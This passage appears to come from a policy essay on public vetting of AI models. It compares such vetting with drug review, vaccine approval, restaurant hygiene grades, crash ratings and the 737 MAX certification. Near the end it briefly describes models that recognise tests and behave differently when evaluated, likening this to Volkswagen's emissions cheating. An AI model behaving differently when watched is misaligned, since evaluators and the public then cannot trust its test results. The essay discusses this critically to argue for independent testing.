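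Either explanation is a reason to worry about a fixed review period for AI, such as the one in the proposed American AI Security Act, because the hardest cases might be approved before the review is finished. If the government published the date of each decision, outsiders could at least see whether approvals clustered in the last few days before the deadline and whether those models caused more problems later.

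Regulators also need enough staff to meet review deadlines. The FDA expected to spend $680 million on reviewing new drugs in 2008, about half of it from company fees. The total is 68 times CAISI's annual budget.

### What full approval did for vaccination

The COVID-19 vaccines offer an unusually direct test of whether an official verdict speeds up adoption. Americans began receiving them under emergency authorisation, and on August 23, 2021 the FDA gave the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine full approval without any change to the vaccine itself.

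Two months earlier, the health research organisation KFF (2021) had found that 31% of unvaccinated adults said full approval would make them more likely to get a shot. Nearly half of those who wanted to "wait and see" said the same. But 57% of unvaccinated adults weren't sure whether the vaccines already had full approval. KFF suspected that many who said approval would make a difference were really expressing a general concern about safety.

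*Vaccine Uptake in the US After Full Food and Drug Administration Approval* (Bailey and Wilson, 2022) estimated how many doses Americans would have received without the approval, based on the earlier American trend and vaccinations in the United Kingdom. It compared that estimate with the actual number up to September 9, when President Biden announced new vaccine mandates.

| Doses after approval | Estimate without approval | Actual number | Difference |
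| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First doses | 7.4 million | 6.2 million | −16% |
| Doses completing a course | 3.4 million | 6.1 million | +77% |
| All doses | 9.8 million | 13.2 million | +36% |

First doses are the better measure of adoption, and in the two and a half weeks after approval there were 1.2 million fewer than the model predicted. In June, roughly 90 million American adults were unvaccinated, and 31% of them is about 28 million people. If a tenth of those people had gone for a shot in that period, they would have added 2.8 million first doses.

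Much of the rise in completed courses probably reflects timing rather than official approval. The second Pfizer dose was due three weeks after the first, so people who got it on schedule during this period had received their first dose before the approval. Many had started in early August, when the Delta variant was spreading quickly. The approval can't be why these people started, though it may have persuaded some of them to go back for a second dose.

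The fall in first doses doesn't prove that approval discouraged people from getting vaccinated, either. Bailey and Wilson suggest that some people distrusted the government, or postponed getting another company's vaccine while they reconsidered their options. The period studied was short, and a forecast based partly on British vaccinations could easily be wrong.

KFF (2021) asked people vaccinated since June about their reasons. 15% called the approval a major reason and 2% called it the main one, while 39% said rising Delta cases were a major reason. The approval figures understate its effect, because many respondents had their first shot before it was granted on August 23.

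Approval may also have increased vaccination indirectly, by prompting employers to require it. The day after the FDA's decision, the Pentagon ordered service members to get vaccinated, and 19% of the recently vaccinated people in KFF's survey said an employer's requirement was a major reason. An official verdict on an AI model could similarly matter more to organisations that choose software for their staff than to individuals.

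The comparison with AI is limited because most American adults had already had a vaccine dose by the time of the approval, so those who remained were unusually reluctant. Vetting might do more for a new kind of AI product that people haven't made up their minds about. Even so, the vaccine case is a strong reason to distrust surveys in which people say outside assurance would make them trust AI more, because their answers to much the same kind of question about the vaccines didn't predict well what happened.

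### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

In January 1998, after a television programme used hidden cameras to show dirty kitchens, Los Angeles County began issuing hygiene grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. Inspectors had visited the restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could now see the results.

*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that restaurants' inspection scores rose by about 5% after hygiene grade cards were introduced. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue had not depended on its hygiene score, but afterwards restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B. The study also found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

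For an AI model that sells at a steady rate for a year, a 5% rise in sales would make up for a delay of only about 17 days. Some of the restaurants' gain probably came from customers who switched from B-grade to A-grade restaurants, which would not increase the total number of people eating out. A good test report could likewise help one AI developer at another's expense without speeding up adoption overall.

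The health result has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from 5 years to 26. They found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades were introduced, and that illness was already falling when they were. The original method also showed almost the same apparent effect in other Southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading. When they corrected the statistical model, the effect in Los Angeles disappeared.

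Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply. They found that admissions in Los Angeles fell clearly compared with central and northern California, but acknowledged that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not statistically significant. The comparison within Southern California matters most because the outbreak was concentrated there, so Ho and colleagues have the stronger argument.

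Without the health result, the finding about scores is also weaker. Scores can rise because kitchens get cleaner or because inspectors become more lenient, and Jin and Leslie had used the fall in illness to argue that kitchens were cleaner. The 5% difference in revenue doesn't depend on the health result, and Ho and colleagues did not re-examine it.

Grades are also only as reliable as the inspections behind them. Ho's earlier study, *Fudging the Nudge*, covered more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and found faults in how grading was designed and applied. In New York, inspectors differed so much that the grades were unreliable.

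Where buyers see a result can also matter. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that when the review site Yelp posted San Francisco's hygiene scores, purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to those for higher-scoring ones. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to get a second alert. A warning about an AI model would probably affect buyers more on the page where they choose the model than in a long system card.

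The restaurant evidence suggests that publishing results can change what people buy, at least when the result is simple and concerns the buyer's own safety. A letter grade would be harder to defend for a frontier model, because a single B could hide both excellent protection of private data and a dangerous skill at hacking.

### Crash ratings

The American government began publishing crash-test results in 1979 and introduced star ratings for 1994 model-year cars. Euro NCAP, a European programme, published its first results in 1997. Both programmes tested cars already legal to sell, so they worked by informing buyers and embarrassing manufacturers rather than by blocking sales.

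Crash ratings reflect real safety reasonably well. Kahane (1994), working for the American road safety agency, studied head-on collisions and adjusted for the weight of the cars. Belted drivers in cars with good test scores were 20–25% less likely to die than those in cars with poor scores. Lie and Tingvall (2002) found that in collisions between cars, the risk of serious or fatal injury was about 30% lower in cars with three or four Euro NCAP stars than in those with two stars or no rating.

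These studies show that trust in the star ratings is warranted. They don't show how many lives the ratings saved, because manufacturers were also responding to new laws and better technology. The effect on sales is just as hard to isolate. The best-known example is the Rover 100, a small car that went out of production about a year after it got one star in the first European tests. But it was based on a design from 1980 and might have been discontinued soon anyway.

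Carmakers design for the tests, sometimes too narrowly. In 2016 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body that insurers fund, tested seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating in a crash on the driver's side. It repeated the crash on the passenger's side, and only one SUV did well enough for the same rating. AI developers could similarly train a model to pass a published test without making it much safer in situations the test doesn't cover.

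Crash ratings are probably the most attractive model for public vetting of AI, because they are easy to understand and don't delay a launch. Unlike tests for dangerous capabilities, they also appeal to the buyer's self-interest, because the person who pays for a safer car usually rides in it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated the nose was too high.

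The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft but had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know how much it had changed. In September 2020 a committee of the House of Representatives concluded that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, and that delegation created conflicts of interest.

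Other countries had usually relied on the FAA's judgement of American aircraft. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the MAX before the United States did. The FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020, after 20 months. The European regulator did its own review and didn't clear it until January 2021.

Trust recovered sooner among airlines. Ryanair ordered 75 more of the aircraft in December 2020, and Southwest ordered 100 in March 2021. Large airlines have only two main suppliers of such aircraft, and switching means retraining crews and waiting years for delivery. A product can therefore keep its buyers even when its certifier loses much of its credibility, which is further evidence that trust and adoption don't always rise and fall together.

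Delegation can also work. The FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades, partly because manufacturers know their aircraft best, while flying became much safer. The MAX failed because the FAA no longer knew enough to challenge what Boeing told it. Outside AI evaluators are often in that position, as METR was with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The White House accord could have the same weakness unless its auditors can see everything the company knows.

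### Why AI is harder to test, and how much that matters

A pill has a few intended uses, and a car has one. A frontier model can write a love letter, diagnose a rash or attack a company's network, so no set of tests covers everything people will do with it. Doctors also prescribe drugs for purposes the FDA never assessed, but the range of those uses is far smaller than a model's.

AI models also change much faster. In the ten months that the FDA allows itself to review an ordinary drug, the lead on Epoch AI's index would typically change about six times. If a regulator reviewed every update as slowly as a new medicine, most of the reviews would be pointless. A regulator would have to reserve full tests for large changes and use quicker checks for the rest.

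There is also less agreement on what to measure in AI models. Engineers can crash two identical cars into identical barriers and expect similar results. But OpenAI struggled to set the marks for its new biology tests, and METR could not get a robust estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Supporters of testing can fairly reply that older industries also began with poor tests. American law did not require proof that a new drug worked until 1962, decades after companies began selling modern medicines. When Euro NCAP began, car makers complained that its standards were so severe that no car could earn four stars for protecting its occupants, but a Volvo did so within months. The 1962 drug law required evidence before testing methods were perfect and left the FDA to judge whether that evidence was good enough, so the tests could improve without a new law each time.

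This reply makes a convincing case for starting now, but it is less convincing as a prediction that AI tests will become as reliable as crash tests. Safety researchers could improve crash tests because they had decades of accident records to check them against, and cars changed slowly enough for the lessons to remain useful. AI developers have only recently begun to disclose incidents regularly, and a hacking test can be out of date within a year.

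The ability of AI models to recognise a test has a precedent in cars. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and turn their pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, whereas a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Researchers exposed the discrepancy by attaching measuring equipment to the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The equivalent for AI is to compare a model's test results with its behaviour in real use, which requires developers to give independent testers access to the model before release and to usage data afterwards.
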